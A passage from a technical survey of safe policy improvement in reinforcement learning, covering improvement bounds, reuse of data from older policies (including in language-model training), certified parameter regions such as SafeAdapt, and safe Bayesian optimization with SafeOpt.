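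The discount factor accounts for most of this data requirement. Metelli and colleagues tested the method with their theoretical sample sizes on a chain of four states, with γ = 0.5 or 0.65. At γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula requires only 2,131 trajectories of eight steps. Their algorithms needed far fewer updates than conservative policy iteration, and the variant with a separate step size for each state was the fastest. Smaller errors allowed larger steps and better final policies but required more data per update.

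Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration in the small maze where they ran Daedalus2 for up to 1,400 trajectories. Conservative policy iteration needed more than 1,400 trajectories to change the policy once. They add that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to provide a practical safety guarantee.

The comparison favours safety tests over step bounds, and the reason applies beyond the maze. A test measures how one candidate would perform, whereas a step bound has to hold in every environment with the same γ and ξ, including those in which each small change leads the policy towards its worst states. Importance weighting needs a lot of data for long trajectories too, but a test can still benefit when the environment is less harsh than the worst case.

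Because of sampling error, a sequence of updates must also share the error budget δ, as a series of safety tests does. Metelli and colleagues point out that their sample sizes cover only a single update. In the example, dividing δ equally among twenty updates raises the requirement from 26 million to 48 million trajectories per update.

### Safe policy gradients

Most current methods do not mix policies. They adjust the numerical parameters of a single policy by following the gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, derive a step bound for such updates. If θ is the list of parameters and Δ the change, then

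J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + Δ · ∇J(θ) − (L/2) · ‖Δ‖².

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient, ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change, and L is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. As before, the bound is an estimated gain minus a penalty that grows with the square of ‖Δ‖. Papini and colleagues calculate L for two common types of policy. One draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, and the other turns scores for a list of actions into probabilities.

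The operator has two choices to make, the step size and the number of trajectories in the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and a larger guaranteed improvement, but it costs more. Papini and colleagues therefore maximise the guaranteed improvement per trajectory. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the error of the gradient estimated from N trajectories is at most c/√N. If g is the length of the estimated gradient, the best choices are

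step size = 1 / (2L) and N = 4c² / g²,

and with probability at least 1 − δ the return then rises by at least g² / (8L).

Each unit of guaranteed improvement requires more trajectories near an optimum, where the gradient is small. Halving g quadruples the batch size and cuts the guaranteed improvement to a quarter, so each unit takes sixteen times as many trajectories. The steps are also tiny, for the same reason as before. With γ = 0.99 and all other constants equal to 1, L is about 8 million for a policy that chooses from a list of actions, so the step size is 0.00000006.

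Extending this guarantee to a whole run increases the data requirement more than it did for Metelli and colleagues. Papini and colleagues obtain c from the variance of the gradient estimate through Chebyshev's inequality, which makes N proportional to 1/δ. Dividing the allowed failure probability equally among twenty updates then requires twenty times as much data for each, whereas a bound that depended logarithmically on 1/δ would require less than twice as much. The formula for N also contains the length of the gradient estimated from those same N trajectories, so the operator cannot know N in advance and has to check the condition as data arrive. A rigorous procedure would therefore need a confidence sequence in place of Chebyshev's inequality.

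Papini and colleagues also assume that the reward captures every kind of damage. Under that assumption, if the first policy is safe and no update lowers the return, every later policy is safe too. The assumption fails if, for example, a robot's reward measures only speed, because the return could then rise at every update while the joints wear out.

### Limited probability ratios with a learned world model

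*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies limits on how far each update can change the policy when the agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts rewards and what happens next. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a screen image, into a short list of numbers that both the policy and the model use as input. The agent can use the model to improve its predictions or to train on simulated trajectories.

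A large policy update can then fail in two ways. First, the model may be wrong about states that the current policy rarely visits, and a policy that looks excellent in the model may lead the agent to those states, much as the robot turned right. Second, the encoder may merge two situations that looked alike under the old policy. Suppose an untried action earns 2 in a situation that occurs 90% of the time and loses 20 in one that occurs 10% of the time. An agent that can tell them apart should take the action only in the common situation. If the encoder merges them and the agent takes the action in both, its average reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

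Delgrange and colleagues require the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to lie between 2 − C and C in every state, for some C between 1 and 2. Their convergence theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a first policy that gives every action a positive probability, and data that cover every state. If each update maximises the average exact advantage within these limits, no state's value decreases, and the policy's return converges to the best possible.

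This theorem allows much larger steps than the trust-region bound because its assumption is stronger. The limit on ratios applies to each state separately, so the best update picks the best allowed probabilities in each state. Keeping the old probabilities is always allowed and gives an average advantage of zero, so the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the return therefore cannot fall. Delgrange and colleagues note that PPO's clipped objective has the same convergence guarantee under the same assumptions. Neither result covers a neural network that gets worse in some states while getting better in others.

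The ratio limit also preserves some coverage, since no action's probability can reach zero. With C = 1.2, however, a probability that starts at 0.5 and shrinks by the full 20% at each update falls below 0.006 after twenty updates.

For the world model, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the real improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts minus an error term. This term grows with the model's average prediction errors on the current policy's data and with the average episode length. The agent can measure and reduce these errors during training because they are averages over its own data. The theorem requires every ratio to stay below 1/γ, so with γ = 0.99 no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% in one update. Suppose the largest ratio is 1.005, episodes last 100 steps on average, and the model predicts every transition perfectly but its reward predictions are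 off by 0.001 on average. The error term is then about 30, so the theorem guarantees a real improvement only when the predicted improvement is larger than that.

The DeepSPI algorithm uses PPO's clipping in place of a strict limit on how far the policy can move. It subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage before clipping, so that the objective does not reward encoder updates for pushing the policy outside the permitted range. DeepMDP, an earlier method, trains on the same prediction errors without clipping them.

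In a small maze with two situations that are easy to merge, PPO merged them and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. The main experiment covered 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time and randomising the start. DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's training signals, and its model predicted transitions more accurately. DreamSPI, a variant that improves the policy only on simulated trajectories, learned sensible behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

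These results show that a learned model and limited updates work well together, but they are not evidence that each update was safe. Delgrange and colleagues compare scores and do not report how often an update lowered the return. Typical clipping ranges of 0.1 or 0.2 are also ten or twenty times wider than their world-model theorem allows at γ = 0.99. DreamSPI, which comes closest to the theorem's setting, had the weakest results.

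All the methods in this family need a new batch of data from the current policy at every update for their guarantees to hold, even when the previous policy was almost identical and its data would be nearly as informative.

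## Improvement bounds when updates reuse data from older policies

If the shop changes its offers only slightly each week, data from last week's visitors can still help show whether the next change is an improvement. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) prove an improvement bound that allows older data to be reused in this way. The bound still compares the new policy with the current one, but its main term can be estimated with data from the last M policies.

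### The generalized bound

Let π_k be the current policy, π_{k−1}, π_{k−2}, … its predecessors, and π a proposed successor. The operator chooses weights ν₀, …, ν_{M−1} that add up to 1, where ν_i is the weight given to data from π_{k−i}. The bound is

J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ G_M(π) − [2γC / (1 − γ)²] · D_M(π).

- G_M(π) is the estimated gain, [1 / (1 − γ)] · Σ_i ν_i · E_{k−i}[(π(a|s) / π_{k−i}(a|s)) · A_{π_k}(s, a)]. Here E_{k−i} is the average over the states and actions in the data from π_{k−i}.
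- D_M(π) is the average total variation distance between π and the M policies, measured in the states that each of them visited and weighted by ν_i.
- C measures how far the new policy's average advantage over π_k can be from zero. It is the largest absolute value of that average in any state.

The importance weight in G_M applies to a single action, so the weights are not multiplied together over a trajectory. The weight corrects for the older policy's choice of action but not for the states that policy reached, and the penalty accounts for the difference in states.

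The proof follows the one for the ordinary trust-region bound, except that it replaces the new policy's states with those of an older policy rather than those of the current policy. Doing this for each of the M policies gives M lower bounds on J(π) − J(π_k), and any weighted average of them is also a lower bound.

With M = 1, all the weight is on the current policy and the formula becomes the ordinary bound, stated with an average distance.

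If π = π_k, both the gain and C are zero, so the earlier argument for repeated updates still applies. Promise (d) holds if the quantities are exact and we always pick the policy with the highest lower bound.

However, old data make it harder to find a policy with a positive bound. G_M(π) is at most C / (1 − γ), so the bound can be positive only if D_M(π) is below (1 − γ) / (2γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. A small enough step always meets this condition with fresh data, but with old data, part of D_M(π) comes from the distance between the older policies and the current one, which a smaller step does not remove. If the policies in the window are on average 0.01 away from the current one, no small update has a positive bound.

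### Shorter steps, taken more often

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two policies is at most the sum of the distances along any chain of policies that connects them. If every update moves the policy by at most d, the new policy is within d of the current one, within 2d of the one before that, and within (i + 1)d of the policy i updates before the current one. The average distance D_M is then at most d times the weighted average of i + 1.

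To keep the penalty as small as it would be with fresh data, the operator must divide the step limit by that average. With equal weights, the average is (M + 1)/2, so a window of three policies halves the allowed step and a window of nine cuts it to a fifth.

Reusing data from older policies lets the operator update more often, in smaller steps. Suppose PPO collects 2,048 observations before each update. With a window of three batches, the operator can update after every 1,024 observations, using the latest 3,072 each time. Two half-sized steps can move the policy as far as one full step, and each uses 50% more data. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2022), in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse*, choose unequal weights that raise the effective sample size by up to 67% in this case without reducing the total movement.

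The 2021 algorithm GePPO modifies PPO to reuse data from older policies. It halves the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 and lowers the learning rate whenever the measured distance between the policies before and after an update exceeds a target. With clipping alone, PPO's distance per update on a simulated walking robot had drifted to almost 40% above the target after a million steps. The drift was worse with a larger network, and performance declined. On six simulated robots, GePPO's final returns were 10% to 44% higher than PPO's, and it needed 15% to 77% less data to match PPO's final return.

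The 2022 paper extends the method to two other algorithms and tests all three on 28 control tasks. The best version with reuse beat the best version without it on 19 tasks and lost on two, and no version learned on the other seven. The comparison somewhat favours reuse, because the versions with reuse used the best of three weightings.

Queeney and colleagues say these algorithms give "approximate" improvement guarantees, meaning that they limit the penalty and therefore the worst possible decline. In the 2022 experiments, this limit was too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.995 and a permitted average distance of 0.1, the penalty can reach 7,960 · C, while no discounted return can exceed 200. The permitted distance is about 40 times the largest distance at which the bound could be positive. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the constant in the penalty may be too large for practical guarantees.

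### Outdated advantage estimates

The generalized bound uses the current policy's advantages, even in states that only older policies visited. GePPO therefore re-estimates the advantages for all old data at every update, correcting the recorded rewards with capped importance weights. Keeping the estimates made when the data arrived takes less computation, but those estimates measure the advantage over an older policy.

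*ExO-PPO* (Wang and Yang, 2026) allows for this by bounding the improvement over the average return of the last M policies, rather than over the return of the current policy. Suppose the last three policies have returns of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. A new policy with a return of 0.62 satisfies such a guarantee because it beats their average of 0.60, but it is 0.08 worse than the current policy, so promise (d) can fail. Promise (c) still holds if the bound is at least zero at every update, because the first new policy is then at least as good as the baseline, and every later one is at least as good as an average of policies that are all at least as good as the baseline.

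Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep the comparison with the current policy and add a second penalty instead:

[4R(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)] · (average over the window of the largest distance between π_k and π_{k−i} in any state),

where R is the largest absolute reward. The new policy does not appear in this term, so no update can reduce it. The operator can only keep the policies in the window close together, with smaller steps or a shorter window. The term is necessary because old advantage estimates count improvements that the current policy has already made as if they were still to come. It also removes the protection against decline. The bound for keeping the current policy can now be negative, so the policy with the highest bound may be worse than the current one.

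The constant in this term is too small when γ is close to 1. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and −1 per step afterwards, with γ = 0.99. An older policy falls with probability 0.001 per step and has a return of 82, while the current policy never falls and has a return of 100. If the window contains both policies and the update leaves the current policy unchanged, the old advantages give an apparent gain of 8.2 and the extra term subtracts only 0.4. The formula therefore implies that the policy improves on itself by 7.8. A valid term would have to grow at least as fast as 1 / (1 − γ)². This strengthens the case for the paper's advice to keep the window's policies close together, but the theorem as stated does not provide a guarantee.

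### When reuse helps PPO and when it hurts

Montenegro and colleagues test two ways of weighting old samples. Uniform weighting divides the new policy's probability for an action by its probability under the policy that took it. The balance heuristic divides by the action's average probability under all policies in the window, much as COPTIMIST does for whole trajectories.

Suppose the current policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and two older ones take it with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. At the start of an update, a sample of this action from the first older policy has a ratio of 5 under uniform weighting, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. The balance heuristic instead divides by the average of the three probabilities, which gives a ratio of 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7. But a fresh sample of the same action also has a ratio of 1.7, where uniform weighting would give 1. The balance heuristic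 keeps more of the old data within range, but PPO may clip some of the fresh data before the policy has changed.

The experiments start from a tuned version of PPO and use four simulated control tasks, with ten runs per setting. PPO adjusts the policy many times per batch, each time on a small group of samples. In the first comparison, the group size stays fixed, so a window of M policies leads to M times as many adjustments. PPO was also run with more passes over the fresh batch alone, to separate the effect of old data from that of extra adjustments. The table gives final returns. Returns on Reacher are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

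| Method | Reacher | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −4.35 | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| PPO, 4 times the passes | −6.76 | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| Uniform, window of 2 | −4.29 | 3,350 | 3,240 | 5,560 |
| Uniform, window of 4 | −4.25 | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| Uniform, window of 8 | −4.15 | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |
| Balance heuristic, window of 4 | −3.99 | 3,230 | 3,110 | 6,170 |
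| Balance heuristic, window of 8 | −3.94 | 2,660 | 2,120 | 5,720 |

Making four times as many passes over fresh data badly damaged the policy on three of the tasks. Making the same number of adjustments with a window of four beat PPO on all of them, so the benefit came from the older data. Increasing the window to eight helped little more, and on Hopper the resulting policy was worse than PPO's.

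Montenegro and colleagues suggest several causes for the failure on Hopper. With a window of eight, the policy was adjusted 2,560 times per batch instead of 320, which can amplify errors in the old advantage estimates. Only 8 of the 64 samples used for each adjustment were fresh. The extra adjustments may also have pushed successive policies further apart.

A second comparison, which used larger groups of samples but the same number of adjustments as PPO, supports this explanation. With a window of eight, returns on Hopper reached 2,750 with uniform weighting and 2,910 with the balance heuristic. Both were above PPO, so old data alone did not cause the harm. On HalfCheetah, a window of eight still did somewhat worse than a window of four, though the difference was within the margin of error. Neither weighting was consistently better. The study measured learning speed and final returns, so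 it does not show how often an individual update made the policy worse.

### Language models trained on older versions' responses

Developers of language models often reuse old data because waiting for fresh data leaves hardware idle. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model. The policy gives the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and each response is a trajectory. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training run in which the longest response at step 100 had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536. Waiting for the longest response to finish can waste up to 88.5% of generation time.

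DORA, a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, runs generation and training in parallel. A slow response continues under the model version that started it, while newer versions begin other responses. The trainer uses responses as they finish, and a sliding window ensures that none comes from a version more than K updates old. On 128 processors, this raised throughput to 2.12 times that of a system that waits for slow responses to finish.

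For a batch in which a share α_i of the responses comes from version π_i, the improvement bound is

J(π) − Σ_i α_i · J(π_i) ≥ G(π) − [2γC / (1 − γ)²] · K · d,

where each update moves the policy by at most d in every state. G is the average estimated gain over the versions, and C is now the largest average advantage over any of them. The factor K · d comes from the triangle inequality.

1. Suppose version π_i is ℓ updates behind the new policy, with ℓ ≤ K. Adding up the distances along the chain of updates gives a total of at most ℓ · d, and hence at most K · d.
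2. This holds in every state, so it also holds on average over the states that π_i visited.
3. The shares α_i add up to 1, so the average distance over all versions is at most K · d too.

If γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the estimated gain is at most 100. With K = 3 and d = 0.001, the penalty is 59, so the bound can certify an improvement if the estimated gain is larger than 59. With K = 8 and the same d, the penalty is 158, so the bound is always negative. For these values of γ and C, K · d has to stay below about 0.005 for the bound to be positive. The penalty is proportional to K when C is fixed, but C can also grow with the distance between the policies, so the penalty may grow as fast as K².

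Like Wang and Yang's bound, this bound compares the new policy with the average of the versions that produced the data, so it allows the new policy to perform worse than the latest version. Hu and colleagues do not report measuring d or checking that the bound was positive. They rely on PPO's clipping to control the effect of old data.

Over the 100 steps of their main comparison, average reward with K = 3 stayed close to that of a system using only fresh data. They also argue that older responses are no worse than fresh ones. Responses from the latest version passed 58.9% of the time and those one version old 55.6%, but the gap almost disappeared when they compared problems of similar difficulty. This argument is weak because they defined difficulty by the pass rate of the same responses. Grouping responses by pass rate and then comparing pass rates within each group would shrink any gap,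 whatever its cause. The analysis also addresses only the quality of old responses, not the effect of training a different policy on them, which is what the bound concerns.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) test that effect more directly by training an eight-billion-parameter model several times with different limits on the age of the data. Higher limits slowed early learning, and a limit of eight versions slowed it most. They also divide a response's age into two parts. If a model starts a response at version 10 and finishes it at version 12, and the trainer uses it at version 15, two updates happened during generation and three while the finished response waited.

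The time finished responses spend waiting to be used is the easier part of the delay to avoid. When too many accumulate, PACE discards the surplus, starting with responses that have waited longest or whose early tokens the current model would give very different probabilities. It matched the accuracy of training on fresh data with 47.1% less processor time. PACE has no improvement guarantee, but it reduces a quantity in the bound, the distance between the trainer's policy and the policies that generated its data.

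### Bounds without a discount factor

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that bounds of this kind do not fit language models. Training usually gives one reward for a whole response and does not discount it, so γ = 1 and the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is infinite. They derive two replacements for responses of at most T tokens. Let μ be the policy that generated the data, ξ the largest absolute reward and D the largest distance between π and μ in any state. The estimated gain L(π) is the average over responses of the reward times Σ_t (r_t − 1), where r_t is the probability of token t under π divided by its probability under μ. The first bound is

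J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1) · D².

The second adds up the distances at the individual tokens:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξ · E_μ[D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T],

where D_t is the distance between the two policies at token t.

*Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the second bound to analyse training on old data. The bound's penalty grows with response length. At a distance of 0.001 per token, a 3,000-token response has a penalty of 12ξ, although the average rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2ξ.

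This second bound can never guarantee an improvement. The average of |r_t − 1| is exactly twice the distance at token t, so L(π) is at most 2ξ times the summed distance, which is half the penalty. The first bound can be positive only if D is below 1 / (T − 1). For responses of 3,000 tokens, no token's probability can then change by more than about 0.0003 in any context.

The bounds can still help identify risky changes, and Qi and colleagues make a strong case against PPO's clipping on these grounds. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range, although the policy has moved by at least 0.19. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although very little probability has moved. Their method, DPPO, instead limits the estimated distance between the old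 and new policies. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability. This never overstates the true distance but may understate it, so DPPO does not strictly enforce a trust region either.

A stability test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. DPPO did, but methods without a trust region collapsed. DPPO also collapsed when it measured distance from probabilities that the training program had recomputed, instead of those with which the model had generated the responses. This agrees with the bounds, which measure distance from the policy that produced the data.

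The two sets of probabilities differ, even when the parameters are identical, because separate programs with small numerical differences generate text and train the model. DORA's triangle argument then needs one more term, since a response can be some distance from the trainer's policy even at K = 0. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch at each token rather than relying on version numbers. Their method, SAT, tightens PPO's clipping for the 10% of tokens with the largest mismatch.

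They compared sending new parameters to the generating program after every training step with sending them after every eight. With the longer interval, two standard variants of PPO collapsed late in training. In one of these runs, accuracy on competition problems peaked near 34% and then fell to about 14%. At the same interval, the best method with SAT reached 34.8%, compared with 33.1% for the same method without it, a difference of about four answers in 240 when each run is measured at its best checkpoint. These results are therefore stronger evidence that training on old data can be dangerous than that SAT makes it safe.

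### Guarantees and methods motivated by them

Apart from the flawed constant described above, these bounds are guarantees about exact expectations. GePPO, the PPO variants with a reuse window, DORA, DPPO and SAT are learning methods motivated by such bounds. None of them checks that its bound is positive before an update, and the bound would usually be negative at the step sizes they use. An update with a negative bound is not necessarily harmful, but the bound does not guarantee that it improves the policy.

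To check a bound, an operator would have to estimate the gain from data. The samples in the window helped train the current policy, and the learner uses them again to search for the next one, so an estimate from them has the selection bias described earlier. The operator would need fresh data, or a margin of error that holds for every policy the search could have chosen.

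## Certifying a set of policies in advance

An operator can also prove once that every policy in a set C is safe, and then let any learning algorithm choose policies from C. Every policy in the resulting sequence is safe because it belongs to C, even if the data used to choose it depend on earlier policies.

1. Every policy in C is safe.
2. The first policy is in C, and whenever an update leaves C, the operator moves the new policy back into it before deployment.
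3. Every deployed policy is therefore in C, and so it is safe.

This argument holds for any number of updates and any data. The learner can train on data that earlier policies generated, or even on the data behind the proof, because the proof covers whichever policy it picks. If the proof is statistical, it must establish that

Pr(every policy in C is safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

If all the certificates in the set are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then the chance that the learner ever picks a policy with a wrong certificate is at most δ, however many updates it makes. Being 95% sure of each policy separately is not enough, because the learner might pick one whose certificate is wrong.

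The argument has three premises. First, the certificate (the proof about C) must be correct. Second, the projection, the step that returns a policy to C, must end inside C, though not necessarily at the nearest point. Rounding the parameters later to save memory might move the policy out of C again. Third, the dynamics and the definition of safety must stay the same, because a change in either could make every policy in C unsafe.

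### A certified box of network parameters

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks. Its method adapts a policy trained on one task, the source task, to a second task while keeping it safe on the first. It builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which shows how to compute regions of parameter space in which every model has a required property.

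The user of SafeAdapt supplies a function that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each. A policy counts as safe if, in every listed state, its most probable action is safe.

This list is the "demonstration data", and Anisimov and colleagues describe their certificate as holding within the distribution of those data. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a dangerous state that is missing from the list, and an updated policy may visit states that the old one never reached. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions so that the list can be complete, in which case the certificate holds in every state the policy visits. The theorem also assumes that the deployed policy always takes its most probable action, because a policy that samples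 its actions could still choose an unsafe one.

The algorithm computes the certified region as follows.

1. Allow each parameter of the trained network to vary by some amount in both directions. Together these ranges form a box in parameter space.
2. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This method, interval bound propagation, gives a range for each output that holds for every policy in the box.
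3. From these ranges, compute a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions in each listed state.
4. Enlarge the box by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows while the lower bound is under a threshold.
5. Check the resulting box, and keep it only if it passes.

The threshold is M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With two safe actions, it is 2/3. If their total probability exceeds 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. Exceeding the threshold is therefore sufficient for the most probable action to be safe, but it is not necessary. A policy that gives two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe action 0.40 falls below the threshold, although its most probable action is safe. A policy that gives the safe actions 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe action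 0.39 has a higher safe total, but its most probable action is unsafe.

SafeAdapt then trains on the second task with PPO and clips every parameter to its range after each gradient step. If a parameter's range is 0.47 to 0.53 and a step moves it to 0.56, clipping returns it to 0.53. Because clipping follows every step, the intermediate policies are safe on the source task, as is the final one.

### Results on two grid worlds

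In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. In the second task, the holes or apples are in different places. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularization method that penalizes changes to parameters important for the source task. The table shows averages over ten runs, measured after training on the second task.

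| Environment | Method | Dangerous source states handled safely | Safe source episodes | Source reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
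| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Neither comparison method preserved all of the safety constraints. SafeAdapt's perfect safety scores follow from the theorem, so the experiment mainly shows that the box left enough room to learn the second task. On a larger lake of 8 × 8 squares, the box left less room, and SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task was 88%, compared with 100% for PPO and EWC. However, PPO handled only 49% of the dangerous source states safely, and EWC 79%.

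The certificate does not cover performance or the hazards of the new task. In Poisoned Apple, reward on the source task was 1.96 before adaptation and 0.91 after. In Frozen Lake, an agent can fall into the new task's holes while it learns where they are. When a policy is updated repeatedly in a single environment, the hazards stay in place, so the certificate covers every deployment.

An operator who has a complete list of unsafe actions could also block them at run time, a method known as shielding. Anisimov and colleagues object that shielding depends on constant intervention and can hide that the policy has forgotten how to act safely. In these two small environments, however, blocking the listed actions would give the same safety without restricting the parameters. The certificate is more useful where the operator cannot add a run-time check, for example because others will run the network.

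### Limits of the box

Interval bound propagation takes little computation, at most about four times as much as running the network once, but its ranges get looser as networks become deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers can become effectively frozen, because small ranges there widen the output ranges so much. In their tests with language models, they kept the model fixed and certified only a single linear layer that classified its output.

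The largest box is not always the most useful. In a test with handwritten digits, a box chosen for its size alone gave an accuracy of 0.20 on the next task. When the algorithm used some data from that task to decide which parameters most needed room to change, accuracy rose to 0.73. The algorithm can use any information about future tasks to choose the box, as long as the final check is sound.

To protect several tasks, the operator keeps the parameters inside the intersection of their boxes. Each new box can only shrink the intersection, so a long series of tasks may leave little room to learn, even though there is no error budget to use up.

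If the required property is an average over a population, such as a classifier's error rate, the certificate also has a sampling error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a 10% limit on errors requires a measured rate of at most 8.8%. One such margin can cover the whole box if the operator finds the worst result in the box for each example and averages them. If the examples influenced the choice of box, the selection bias described earlier returns.

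### Sets that grow with data

A fixed set excludes policies that later data would show to be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a few policies known to be safe and enlarges the set as it learns. It assumes that similar policies have similar returns. If two policies are a distance D apart, their returns differ by at most L · D, for a known constant L. A new policy enters the set when some policy already in it satisfies

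(lower bound on its return) − L · D ≥ floor.

Suppose a policy has one parameter with eleven settings, and the floor is 0.50. The return changes by at most 0.10 between neighbouring settings, so L = 0.10. At first, the operator knows only that setting 2 is safe.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

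After some trials, the lower bound for setting 2 reaches 0.61. Settings 1 and 3 must then have returns of at least 0.51, so they enter the set. Trials of setting 3 raise its lower bound to 0.68, which guarantees a return of at least 0.58 for setting 4, so setting 4 enters too. Setting 5 enters once the lower bound for setting 4 reaches 0.61. The expansion to the right stops there because, even with unlimited data, the lower bound for setting 5 cannot exceed 0.54, which guarantees only 0.44 for setting 6.

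The operator never reaches setting 10, the best one, because the unsafe setting 6 lies in between. If a setting is close enough to a known one to enter the set, so is every setting between them. All of these must be safe, so the set cannot extend past setting 6. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best policy reachable from the starting set, here setting 3. Measurement error shrinks the reachable set further. If the operator can determine returns only to within 0.05, the set includes only settings 1 to 4, although 0 and 5 are also safe.

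If the operator cautiously assumes that the constant L is 0.20, no setting can ever join setting 2 in the set. If they assume 0.05, the lower bound of 0.68 for setting 3 seems to guarantee at least 0.53 for setting 6, so an unsafe policy enters the set.

The floor also has to be below the starting policy's return. If the operator wants no policy to be worse than setting 2 and sets the floor at 0.65, SafeOpt can never add setting 2's neighbours to the safe set, because a correct lower bound for setting 2 cannot exceed 0.65. SafeOpt can therefore satisfy a relaxed form of promise (c) that permits some loss. It does not satisfy promise (d), since the learner may move from setting 3 to setting 5 to gather information.

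### Why all the bounds must hold at once

Setting 5 entered because of a bound on setting 4, which entered because of a bound on setting 3. A single false bound can admit an unsafe policy. The algorithm also decides where to experiment from its earlier results, and it checks the bounds after every trial. SafeOpt therefore needs

Pr(every lower bound is correct, for all policies and all rounds) ≥ 1 − δ.

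Certifying a set of policies in advance extends a confidence sequence from one policy to every candidate policy. If the bounds for all candidates hold simultaneously, every policy that ever enters the certified set is safe.

SafeOpt computes its bounds with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at untried points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The lower bound is the prediction minus β times the uncertainty. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a common choice for round t:

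β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here B limits the size and roughness of the unknown function, R describes the noise, and γ measures how much the first t − 1 observations could reveal about the function. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.2. The operator doesn't divide δ among updates, but protection for all rounds still requires a multiplier β that grows with γ.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that all earlier implementations they know of used a constant instead, usually 2, which removes the guarantee. Their simulations showed that such shortcuts can produce false bounds even in easy settings. Newer formulas give valid bounds that are often only slightly wider, but they still require B, which engineers currently have no reliable way to derive. Setting B too low led to significant safety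 violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a deliberately high value of B from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. LoSBO, the algorithm from Fiedler and colleagues, does not use B in its safety rule. It needs only L and a limit on the size of the noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics or detailed simulations.

### From settings to full policies

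*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the growing set to tasks in which actions change later states. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode, for example from collisions, is at most d. The true dynamics are unknown, so the algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible models of them from a Gaussian process. A policy enters the set if its expected cost is at most d − m in every sampled model, where m is a safety margin.

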